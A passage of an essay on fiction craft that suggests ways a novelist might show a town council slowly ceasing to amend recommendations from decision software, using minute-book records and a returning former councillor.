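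The novelist could instead use a yes-or-no record, like the one of whether the lake froze. Pell might leaf through the old minute books, where a column shows whether members amended each recommendation. The early pages have a "yes" every few lines, and the latest have almost none. Readers would see the change without explanation. Unlike the lake record, though, the column doesn't show whether anything has been lost, because the councillors could have given up or the software could have improved. If the software used to get 15 per cent of cases wrong and now gets 1 per cent wrong, even a fully alert committee would have gone from 30 amendments a year to two.

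Someone who left before the change could ask the questions that Pell no longer thinks of. Suppose a former councillor comes home after fifteen years in New Zealand and asks from the public seats who decided to close the bridge. Somebody has to explain, as Netherton explains the Jackpot to Flynne in *The Peripheral*. But while Flynne learns that most of humanity has died, the former councillor learns that the buses run on time and children can cross safely outside the school. The clerk, who wants to lock up, agrees when she says that people used to argue more.
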